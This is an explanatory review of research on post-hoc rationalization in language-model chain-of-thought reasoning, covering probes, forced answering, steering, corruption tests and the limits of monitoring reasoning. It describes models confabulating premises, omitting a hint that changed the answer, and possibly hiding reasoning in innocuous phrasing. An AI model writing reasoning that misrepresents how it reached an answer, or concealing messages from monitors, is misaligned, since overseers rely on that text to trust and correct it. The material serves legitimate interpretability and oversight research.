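# Post-hoc rationalization in language model reasoning and how to detect it

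## What post-hoc rationalization is and how researchers look for it

Post-hoc rationalization is written reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already settled on. Psychologists and philosophers already used the term for people who justify a decision after making it. Large language models often write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On hard problems, these steps help the model reach the answer, and a model that skips them often gets it wrong. On easier problems, the model may settle on an answer before it starts writing or partway through, and the rest of the text only justifies that answer.

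A question about football shows the difference. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small language models whether sentences like "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" are plausible. The model must answer yes or no, and the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:". Suppose a model writes that Mbappé is a footballer, that going in studs up is a kind of tackle in football, and that the sentence is therefore plausible.

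The model could have reached its answer in two ways. It may have favoured neither answer when the prompt ended, then answered yes because it had written that Mbappé is a footballer and linked the tackle to the same sport. In that case, it would have answered no if it had written that he plays tennis. Or the question alone may have produced a yes before any reasoning, and the model then wrote two sentences that fit that answer. If so, it might still have answered yes after writing that he plays tennis, with or without changing the next sentence to justify it.

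Reasoning that produced an answer can match, word for word, reasoning written to justify an answer the model had already chosen, because the facts that lead to a correct answer are also the facts that best defend it. The reasoning always comes before the answer on the page, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this order doesn't mean the reasoning caused the answer. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to find out what the model would have answered if the reasoning had been different, or what was happening inside the model before it began writing the reasoning.

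### Why it matters to people who oversee models

Some developers now rely on written reasoning to check what their models are doing. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes monitoring the chain of thought as the company's "primary bet" for testing whether its alignment training has worked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors with access to only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning.

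Pachocki supports the method by arguing that training rewards the outcome and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, so reasoning models have no direct incentive to hide anything in their reasoning. That is a fair argument, but a model with no reason to conceal its reasoning can still write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) note that the same kind of training rewards a correct final answer whether or not the answer depends on the written reasoning.

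The gap is widest on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring should work best on tasks that are too hard for the model to do this way, and that is all Pachocki claims for it. But the range of such tasks is shrinking. Pachocki says the ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

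A rationalization also does harm by being convincing. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust that reasoning would look for the wrong fault. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It judged that 217 of them based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. GPT-4o worked from excerpts, so these figures are estimates, but the assumption is clearly common.

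### How a model can hold an answer it has not written

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the football experiment, has 42 layers, and each vector has 3,584 numbers. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs another pass to get the next.

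So each pass outputs one token but computes much more than that token. At the colon after "step by step", the next word will probably be "Kylian" whichever answer the model later gives. The activations at the colon have to produce that word, but they can also hold other information derived from the question, including something equivalent to "plausible". When the model processes later tokens, its layers can use the activations of earlier tokens directly, so an answer can pass from the end of the prompt to the end of the response without appearing in the text between.

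A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps of computation it can do in one pass. Matching a player to a sport fits easily, but a long chain of arithmetic may not, and then the model needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is the main reason to expect rationalization on easy questions and real reasoning on hard ones.

### The tools

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, here usually the answer the model will eventually give, whether or not it is correct. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon for several hundred questions. They then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", which gave a direction pointing from "no" towards "yes". The probe's score for a new question is how closely the activations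 align with that direction.

Researchers usually report a probe's success as **AUC**, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For example, suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions that the model later answers yes, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two that it answers no. The yes has the higher score in three of the four possible yes-no pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but not that the model uses that information.

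**Forced answering** needs no access to activations. The researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues, who called it early answering, cut each piece of reasoning after every sentence, starting with no reasoning, and counted how often the forced answer matched the one the model gave after the full text. If the answers already match after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change the answer. However, the model runs a few more forward passes when it reads the request to answer, and it may work out part of its answer then.

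A **text monitor** is a second model that reads and judges the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the opening part of another model's reasoning and asked which option, if any, that model had committed to. The monitor could reply "N/A". Otherwise, it might have solved the question from its own knowledge instead of judging the reasoning it was given.

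Boppana and colleagues ran all three methods on the same reasoning, which makes for a useful comparison because each method uses different information. When a probe or a forced answer gives the final answer well before the monitor can find it, the model has information it has not yet put into words. They call this kind of reasoning performative. The term overlaps with post-hoc rationalization but is a little broader, because it also covers a model that works out its answer in the first third of the text and then continues as if still undecided.

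Unlike these methods, which only observe the model, **steering** adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, so that researchers can see what changes. If *x* is the activation vector and *w* is the probe's direction from "no" to "yes", steering replaces *x* with *x* + *αw*, where *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* pushes towards "no". Any large enough push can disrupt a model's output, so Cox and colleagues compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*. In one of their examples, the model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered no. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. Inventing a false premise to support an answer is called confabulation.

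### Unnecessary, wrong and incomplete reasoning

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the model reached its answer. Each step should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose every important cause, and the steps should be sound. Post-hoc rationalization mainly violates the second condition, because the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning. The other failures often occur with it, so people confuse them, but each can occur alone.

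Liu, Williams-King and their co-authors define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning "entirely unnecessary for the model to arrive at its answer", and one of their measures compares the probability of the answer with and without the reasoning text. But a model may still use text it doesn't need, just as someone who knows that twelve twelves are 144 can work it out on paper and let a slip there change the answer. When Cox and colleagues asked models to spot anachronisms, the models nearly always kept their answers when dots replaced the reasoning, so they could do without it. Yet they switched more than half the time when misleading reasoning replaced it, so they were not ignoring the text.

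Reasoning can also include unnecessary detours. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which steps logically support which others, then measure how strongly the model relies on each earlier step when it predicts the next. If the model relies on each step of a detour, its reasoning is inefficient but still faithful. A direct argument is efficient, but it is unfaithful if the model relies on something the argument leaves out.

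A model can reason badly without rationalizing. If it writes that "studs up" is a cricket term, and that mistake leads it to conclude that the Mbappé sentence is implausible, then the text accurately records a bad argument. Barez and colleagues agree that faithfulness does not strictly require soundness. A rationalization can also consist entirely of true statements and valid steps. Similarly, Liu, Zhang and Lei found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. Grading the reasoning for errors is therefore a poor way to find rationalization.

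Errors in a model's written reasoning sometimes show that steps are missing. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have given a different perimeter, so the model did some of the work without writing it down. This doesn't show that the model had the final answer from the start, because it may have corrected one intermediate value and gone on reasoning.

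The last of the three, reasoning that omits a cause, is the hardest to distinguish from rationalization. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and a prompt that falsely hints that the sides add up to 32. A model might work through the problem properly, then copy 32 from the hint at the final sum without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues rightly use this case to illustrate a failure of dependence, because the written steps do not produce the 32. The omission shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not when the model settled on 32. The model may have adopted it on first reading the prompt and written the steps to make it look derived, or it may have had no answer until the last line. Further evidence is needed to tell which happened.

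Rationalization and unfaithfulness can also occur separately. A model might recognize in a single pass that both halves of the Mbappé sentence belong to football, decide on yes, and then write down exactly those reasons. The text comes after the decision but still describes it correctly. Lanham and colleagues allow for this and for the reverse, in which reasoning that shapes the answer is unfaithful for some other reason, such as information hidden in the phrasing. Some evidence suggests that the two differ in practice. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they initially leaned strongly toward one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the leaning was weak.

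### Two working definitions

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion "has already been guaranteed". This definition is based on timing, so forced answering is a natural way to test for it. Once further sentences stop changing the answer, the researchers count the rest of the reasoning as post-hoc.

Cox and colleagues start from nearly the same idea, that the answer is determined before the reasoning, but they add a causal condition. They call something in the activations a "pre-committed answer" only if it both predicts the final answer and influences it. A probe can establish that it predicts the answer, but establishing influence requires an intervention such as steering.

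The two criteria can disagree about the same response. Suppose the activations at the colon already point to yes, and the model then derives yes from its own sentences, but would have answered no if the sentences had led there. Forced answering returns yes at every cut, so the reasoning counts as post-hoc by that test but not by the causal condition, because the early yes had no effect on the final answer. A second test from Lanham and colleagues, which inserts mistakes into the reasoning, could detect the difference. If the early yes does push the model towards its final answer, but a strong enough argument in the reasoning could overturn it, the causal condition holds even though the answer was not guaranteed. Cox and colleagues think many of their cases look like this, with an early answer "held defeasibly".

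Influence can also reach the answer by more than one route. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from prompt to reasoning to answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the text. The shortcut fits a model that ignores what it has written, but it fits the Messi example less well, where the early push seems to have shaped the premises and the false premise does support the answer. If the model relied on that premise, deleting it might well change the answer, and a test would show strong dependence on the text even though the reasoning was a rationalization.

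Neither definition specifies how firm an early answer has to be. If a model would output yes seven times in ten when stopped at the colon, yes is the more likely answer, but it is hardly settled.

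## What it would mean for an answer to be settled

Researchers differ on how much more than a leaning it takes to call an answer settled. Their studies rely on six criteria, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Someone who has watched the model answer the same prompt before can predict the answer.
2. A probe can read the answer from the activations.
3. The model would give the answer if stopped now.
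4. The answer stays the same through all the reasoning the model goes on to write.
5. Reasoning that pointed the other way would not overturn it.
6. The early answer causes the final one.

Each of these can hold without the next. For example, a model that counts reliably gives a predictable answer to a counting question, but its activations need not contain that answer before it starts counting.

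Activations can also hold an answer that the model doesn't give. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes an experiment on arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied the activations of single tokens from written reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same problem directly. The second run often gave the correct answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. The copied activations may have held only part of the solution, since the second run also had the question to work from, but they held more than the written answer showed.

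A model may later change the answer it would give now. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b often passed through one or more wrong guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, before it reached the answer it kept. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures separately whether the model can answer correctly at a given point and whether it would still do so at every later point. Both measurements count only correct answers, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer is never counted as committed.

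A model that keeps an answer through the rest of its own reasoning may still change it if that reasoning is altered. Scalena and colleagues looked for the commitment boundary, the sentence at which the forced answer jumps to the final answer and then stays there. They then altered numbers in the text after that sentence, using gpt-oss-20b on problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers, but in only 72% when they changed half.

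Finally, a model's answer can stay the same despite every contrary argument even if its early answer has no effect on its final one. If the question is whether 7 is odd, the model can work that out again on the last line, so erasing the early "yes" from its activations would not change the final answer.

The order is only a rough guide, because an answer can meet a stronger criterion without meeting all the weaker ones. An early answer can influence the final one and still be overturned by a good counterargument. A forced answer can also be more accurate than any answer a probe can decode, because the model gets extra forward passes to produce it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on almost all of its 12 tasks, a probe on the first few reasoning tokens was less accurate than the model answering directly.

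### The limit on any probe before the reasoning starts

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) make the first criterion precise in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* by defining *p*₀(*a*) as the probability that the model ends with answer *a*, given the prompt alone. They estimate it by running the model repeatedly on the prompt, choosing tokens with the usual randomness, and counting how often each answer comes up. They also restart the model 16 times from every 16th token of the reasoning to see how the probabilities change.

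This quantity limits what any probe can achieve before the first reasoning token. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so they are the same in every run. A probe that reads them must make the same prediction every time. If it predicts *g*(*q*) for question *q*, it is right in a share *p*₀(*g*(*q*)) of the runs, which cannot exceed the share of the most common answer. Averaged over questions, this gives:

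accuracy ≤ average over *q* of max*ₐ* *p*₀(*a* | *q*)

If three prompts have most common answers with shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and each is run 100 times, the best possible probe is right in 100, 90 and 60 runs, or 250 out of 300 (83.3%). A larger probe or a better choice of layer cannot improve on this. On the third prompt, the 40 runs that ended in a less common answer began with exactly the same activations as the other 60. Random token choices separated them later, so the model had not settled on its answer at the colon in any of those 100 runs.

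Cox and colleagues report AUC, which has a different upper limit from accuracy. If yes is the most common answer to all three prompts, that limit is about 0.82. Their models also sampled with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, so a probe with an AUC below 1 in their experiments may still have captured all the available information about the answer.

Estimates of this ceiling tend to be too high when there are few samples. If a model is split fifty-fifty on a question, its most common answer over 16 runs will have an average share of about 0.6. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, every run is identical, so the ceiling is 1.0 for every question, however hard.

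### Fixed by the prompt but not yet computed

A high ceiling doesn't mean that a probe can read the answer from the start. Suppose the question is whether 7 appears an odd number of times in the string 4 7 7 1 7 2. It appears three times, so the answer is yes, but one more 7 would make it no. A model that writes out a running count without mistakes will answer yes in every run. The prompt determines the answer, but the model still has to go through the digits to find it. On a similar task, Xu and colleagues found that a probe did no better than guessing until the model had almost finished counting.

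Two sensible measures therefore disagree about when the model settles on an answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues date commitment to the earliest point after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 to the end. They measure this by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a model that counts reliably meets the threshold before it writes anything. If a researcher forced it to answer at that same point, it would have to guess. Read literally, the timing-based definition from Lanham and colleagues would classify the counting as post-hoc, even though the counting produces the answer. The definition is useful only if it requires the model itself to have reached the conclusion by that point.

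A model sometimes cannot compute an answer in a single forward pass, because each dependent step takes at least one layer and the number of layers is fixed. A written token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the calculation can continue from there.

Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers, the type of network behind these models, with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. With enough written steps, transformers can solve problems in classes that researchers believe are much larger.

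Tracking shuffled cups is a problem that is probably outside TC⁰. Someone lays out five cups, swaps them many times, and asks for the final order. With written reasoning, a model can note the order after each swap, which takes little work each time. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) lists this problem among those that researchers believe transformers cannot solve in general without written steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar limit for following one of two chains of arrows to its end. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which contains the cup problem. This is a standard but unproved conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first limits for multi-layer models of this type that need no such assumption.

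Parity is a less clear example than its popularity suggests. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can count, so parity is in TC⁰. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot compute parity if they use "hard" attention, which selects only the top-scoring position, but real models blend information from many positions. Their trouble with long strings probably comes more from what they learn in training than from limits on what their architecture can compute.

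*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests the theory on a family of problems that includes the cup game. Small transformers trained from scratch solved them perfectly at every length when they wrote out the steps, and fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Open-weight reasoning models also fell back to the baseline without their written steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that allowing slightly more steps strictly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve.

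So for some questions, the correct answer cannot be settled before the reasoning starts. But the proofs concern inputs that grow without limit while the model stays the same size, and a model with dozens of layers may well follow a few swaps in one pass. A model can also favor an answer it cannot work out, in which case the early answer is a guess that the reasoning may or may not correct.

### Measuring when a model commits

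In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine two of the criteria: what the model would answer now and whether that answer stays the same. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether the sum was even. The model had to reply in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no.

At every token before the verdict, they calculated how probable it was that the model would continue with a phrase such as "Verdict: yes". The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and they added up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. If *S*(yes) and *S*(no) are the logarithms of the two totals, the measure is the log-odds:

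*δ* = *S*(yes) − *S*(no)

At *δ* = 0 the two answers are equally likely. If we count only yes and no, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*δ*)), so *δ* = 2 means about 88% for yes and *δ* = −2 means about 88% for no.

They then define three quantities. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can identify the verdict. Commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, *δ* is at least 2 in size, and the favoured answer never changes again. Lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset. An invented trace shows how this works:

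| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *δ* | 2.6 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.1 | "yes" appears |

Token 1 has a large enough *δ*, but the preference flips at token 2. At token 3 yes is ahead again, but by too small a margin. Token 4 meets all the conditions, and the dip to 1.4 at token 6 doesn't matter because yes is still ahead. The commitment time is 4, the onset is 8 and the lead is 4 tokens.

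On the sums, Qwen3-4B had a mean lead of 17.4 tokens, or 19.7 with a reworded prompt and 17.2 when the verdict was "affirmative" or "negative". On a task that asked whether *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*, the mean lead was 31.1 tokens. The verdict in that task came after about 37 tokens on average, so the model had usually committed within the first few tokens. On the even-or-odd questions, it committed more than halfway through its reply. One would expect this difference, because rough sizes are often enough to compare two sums, while parity depends on the last digit of every number.

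The even-or-odd leads are less impressive than they look. The fourth line of the reply already gives the answer away with the word "even" or "odd", but the program waits for the verdict on the fifth. The median lead on these questions was only 9 or 10 tokens, and some of those tokens came after the answer was already visible. In a stricter replication, the mean leads fell to 13.7 tokens on the comparison and between 3.5 and 4.7 on the even-or-odd questions, which is barely enough to write the label before the verdict.

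The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of those, it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before giving it. In the other two, it never met the conditions for commitment.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so cutting the reply at various points and letting the model continue would not show when its verdict was settled. The model would choose the same tokens as before and reproduce the original reply from any cut, even if it had been evenly balanced between the two verdicts until the last moment. Calculating *δ* avoids this problem because it compares both possible verdicts at each point.

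Calculating the commitment time requires knowing how the reply ends. The researchers also tried a rule that used only the text so far, stopping once *δ* reached 2 and the last three signs agreed. It predicted the verdict correctly about 52% of the time on the even-or-odd questions and 95% of the time on the comparisons. So the model can strongly favour one verdict early in an even-or-odd reply and later reverse it. In the replication, rules tuned on similar replies were right at least 90% of the time.

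*δ* measures a preference between particular phrases, so the result also depends on which phrases the researchers score. They also calculated *δ* using the bare word "yes" or "no" instead of the full verdict line. The two versions rose and fell together almost perfectly, but with the reworded prompt they indicated different answers at 11% of the points tested.

Little evidence suggests that this preference controls the verdict. Zhang and colleagues steered the activations to push *δ* up or down, and at the greatest strength they moved it in the intended direction in 68% of cases. But the average shift was only 0.12, against a typical margin of 2.58, and the favoured answer flipped in fewer than 2% of cases. None of the model's written verdicts changed. Stronger steering might have had more effect, but the experiment shows commitment in the sense of a stable preference, without showing that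 the preference causes the answer.

### Is it efficient to settle early?

Cox and colleagues argue that rationalization is a useful strategy for a model with limited computation. If a model is already confident in an answer, working it out again uses tokens and adds little. This should lead the model to write less when it is confident, and to give less weight to reasoning that contradicts its first answer.

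The second of these can be sensible. Suppose a model's first answer to yes-or-no questions is right 95% of the time, its written reasoning is right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. The two will disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the first answer will be right in about three-quarters of those. But when the first answer is wrong, the same behavior leads the model to invent premises or ignore its own argument.

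Whether early answers are good enough depends on the task. When Cox and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on spotting anachronisms, it scored 77.6% answering directly and 67.2% after reasoning. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with reasoning.

To test the saving, Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever a probe on the first five tokens showed a confident answer. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of questions in a common-sense set, 12.4% in a general-knowledge set, and none of the parity questions, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. This suggests that reasoning adds almost nothing on some easy questions. Across all 12 tasks, however, the model skipped reasoning on only 2.8% of questions, so cases where a probe could safely trigger a skip were rare.

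Efficiency can explain why a model keeps an early answer, but not why it then writes thousands of tokens justifying it. If efficiency were the main pressure, the model would stop once it had settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B typically reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, and both then kept going. Stopping at that point cut token use by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The study excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so at least the early part of the reasoning was useful.

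Models also do not always discount reasoning that contradicts a confident first answer. On the anachronism task, probes could predict the first answer almost perfectly in advance, yet misleading reasoning often overturned it. The models in that experiment had not gone through the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, and the argument may hold better for models that have. For now, the argument is a plausible explanation of why rationalization can be advantageous, but there is only partial evidence that this is why models do it.

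### Are worries about unfaithful reasoning overstated?

If an early answer is often right and the reasoning merely reports it, perhaps nothing has gone wrong. nostalgebraist (2024) argues this in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and objects that studies of unfaithfulness mostly test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone, which is a narrower question than whether the text reflects the model's thinking.

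A model can fail that test even when its text accurately reports a decision it has already made. It can also pass with misleading text, if it hides information in its choice of words and bases its answer on that information.

nostalgebraist compares experiments that corrupt the reasoning to a strange psychology study. The experimenter asks which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to say the last word. "Italian" would be consistent and "French" would be true, and the experimenter calls you unfaithful if you say "French". On this view, a model that ignores planted errors may simply know better, and the result tells us little about the reasoning it writes when left alone.

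The comparison is fair for questions as easy as this one. It also shows that such experiments establish that the model had access to the answer by some route other than the text. That access is a large part of what it means for an answer to be settled, but it doesn't prove dishonesty.

The more ambitious part of the post concerns hard questions, where a long calculation has to pass through the written tokens. The text therefore lets readers see some of the extra thinking that makes these models capable. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots normally removes the benefit of reasoning. Models need special training to make any use of the dots, and even then the dots only let them do more work in parallel, not carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps.

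The theory of single forward passes supports this, with two qualifications. First, *Ceiling of a Task* notes that its results hold even if the steps are not faithful or readable by humans. Second, the argument covers only the work that has to go through the text. An answer that the model worked out while reading the prompt can reach the last line through the activations, so the argument does not rule out rationalization on the questions where it is most likely.

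One of the post's supporting claims was wrong. nostalgebraist wrote that an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed the reasoning staying roughly the same while a hint in the prompt changed the answer. A commenter, Reed, pointed out that the reasoning changes too. When a user expressed doubt that "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a sensible sentence, the model wrote that the phrase is uncommon in soccer and never mentioned the user's opinion. nostalgebraist accepted the correction but stood by the conclusion, replying that people argue this way all the time and that models learn it from their writing. That may well explain the behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the text to find out why a model acted, and making up a new reason is a worse fault than leaving out one of several.

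Another commenter, maxnadeau, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, agreed that written reasoning is a promising way to supervise models and suggested worrying more about hidden messages than about rationalization. A model that encodes its real reasoning in innocent-looking text could carry out long plans unnoticed, whereas reasoning that plays no part in producing the answer cannot support one.

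Later work partly supports nostalgebraist. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded from its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning might contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even when it leaves things out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) re-examined reasoning that a common test labels unfaithful because it omits a hint that changed the answer. For some models, more than half of it was faithful by other measures. Both findings weaken the claim nostalgebraist set out to attack, that written reasoning is useless. Monitoring a particular piece of reasoning still requires knowing whether the answer depended on it.

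## Tests that remove, shorten or corrupt the written reasoning

The most direct way to learn whether an answer depended on the written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. These tests need only the model's outputs, as long as the experimenter can edit the text and let the model continue from it. Most derive from four tests that Lanham and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2023.

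### The four original tests

The main experiments used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each.

For early answering, the researchers plotted how often the forced answer matched the final one against the share of the reasoning the model had seen, then measured the area above the curve. If the answers match 60% of the time with none of the reasoning, 70% with a quarter, 80% with half, 90% with three-quarters and 100% with all of it, the area is 0.20. An area of 0 would mean that the reasoning never changed the answer.

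In the second test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the chat model wrote the rest. One question said that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

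| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
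| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on the three school science sets. How often reasoning changes the answer is a poor guide to whether it helps. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but added only one point of accuracy, so it must have turned almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. A lack of improvement on a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model settled its answers in advance.

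Adding mistakes changed more answers than early answering did on every task. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model writes new text after the mistake, and resampling can change the answer even without a mistake. Multiple-choice options can also hide a mistake's effect. In the Huhulian question, the option closest to 6% is 7.2%, so a model that followed the mistake and then chose the nearest option would have appeared to ignore it.

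The other two tests address rival explanations of why reasoning helps. If the benefit came only from the extra forward passes, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots should also help. Accuracy did not rise with any number of dots, and on two tasks it fell slightly. If the benefit came from information hidden in the phrasing, rewording the reasoning should remove the benefit. A model that could not see the question paraphrased the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the chat model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed.

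These results concern one model from 2023, and they measure accuracy, not whether the answer stays the same. Later researchers have adapted the filler test to check whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava replace all of the reasoning with a single "..." and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. They use one ellipsis because they had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

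### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared answers with and without reasoning across a family of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Removing the reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the largest model's on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that a model relies on its reasoning when it is capable enough to use it but still needs it to solve the task.

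Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that a weak model can agree with itself for a trivial reason, such as always picking option A. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and divided:

normalized agreement = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

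With this correction, most of the apparent post-hoc reasoning in the small Pythia models disappeared. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones. But the corrected measure also tracked accuracy closely (R² of 0.74, up from 0.025 before the correction), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about faithfulness from it.

Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A keeps its letter after every shuffle, so the correction divides its score by 1. With four options, a model that always finds the correct answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the correction divides its score by 0.25, which quadruples it.

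The underlying doubt is still justified, because two sets of mostly correct answers have to agree most of the time. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested on ARC Easy scored 96% both with and without reasoning, so its answers had to match on at least 92% of the questions, even if it relied on the reasoning when it was available. This agreement shows that the model could answer most of these questions without the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote.

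### Not needing the reasoning and ignoring it

Cox and colleagues ran two tests that separate these possibilities. For each of their five models and four tasks, they took 50 responses in which the model had reasoned to the correct answer. In one test, they replaced the response with "... So the best answer is:" and let the model finish. In the other, they had GPT-5 edit the model's reasoning as lightly as possible, for example by adding a negation or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

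The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, first with the ellipsis and then with the misleading reasoning.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logical deduction | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social norms | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
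| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

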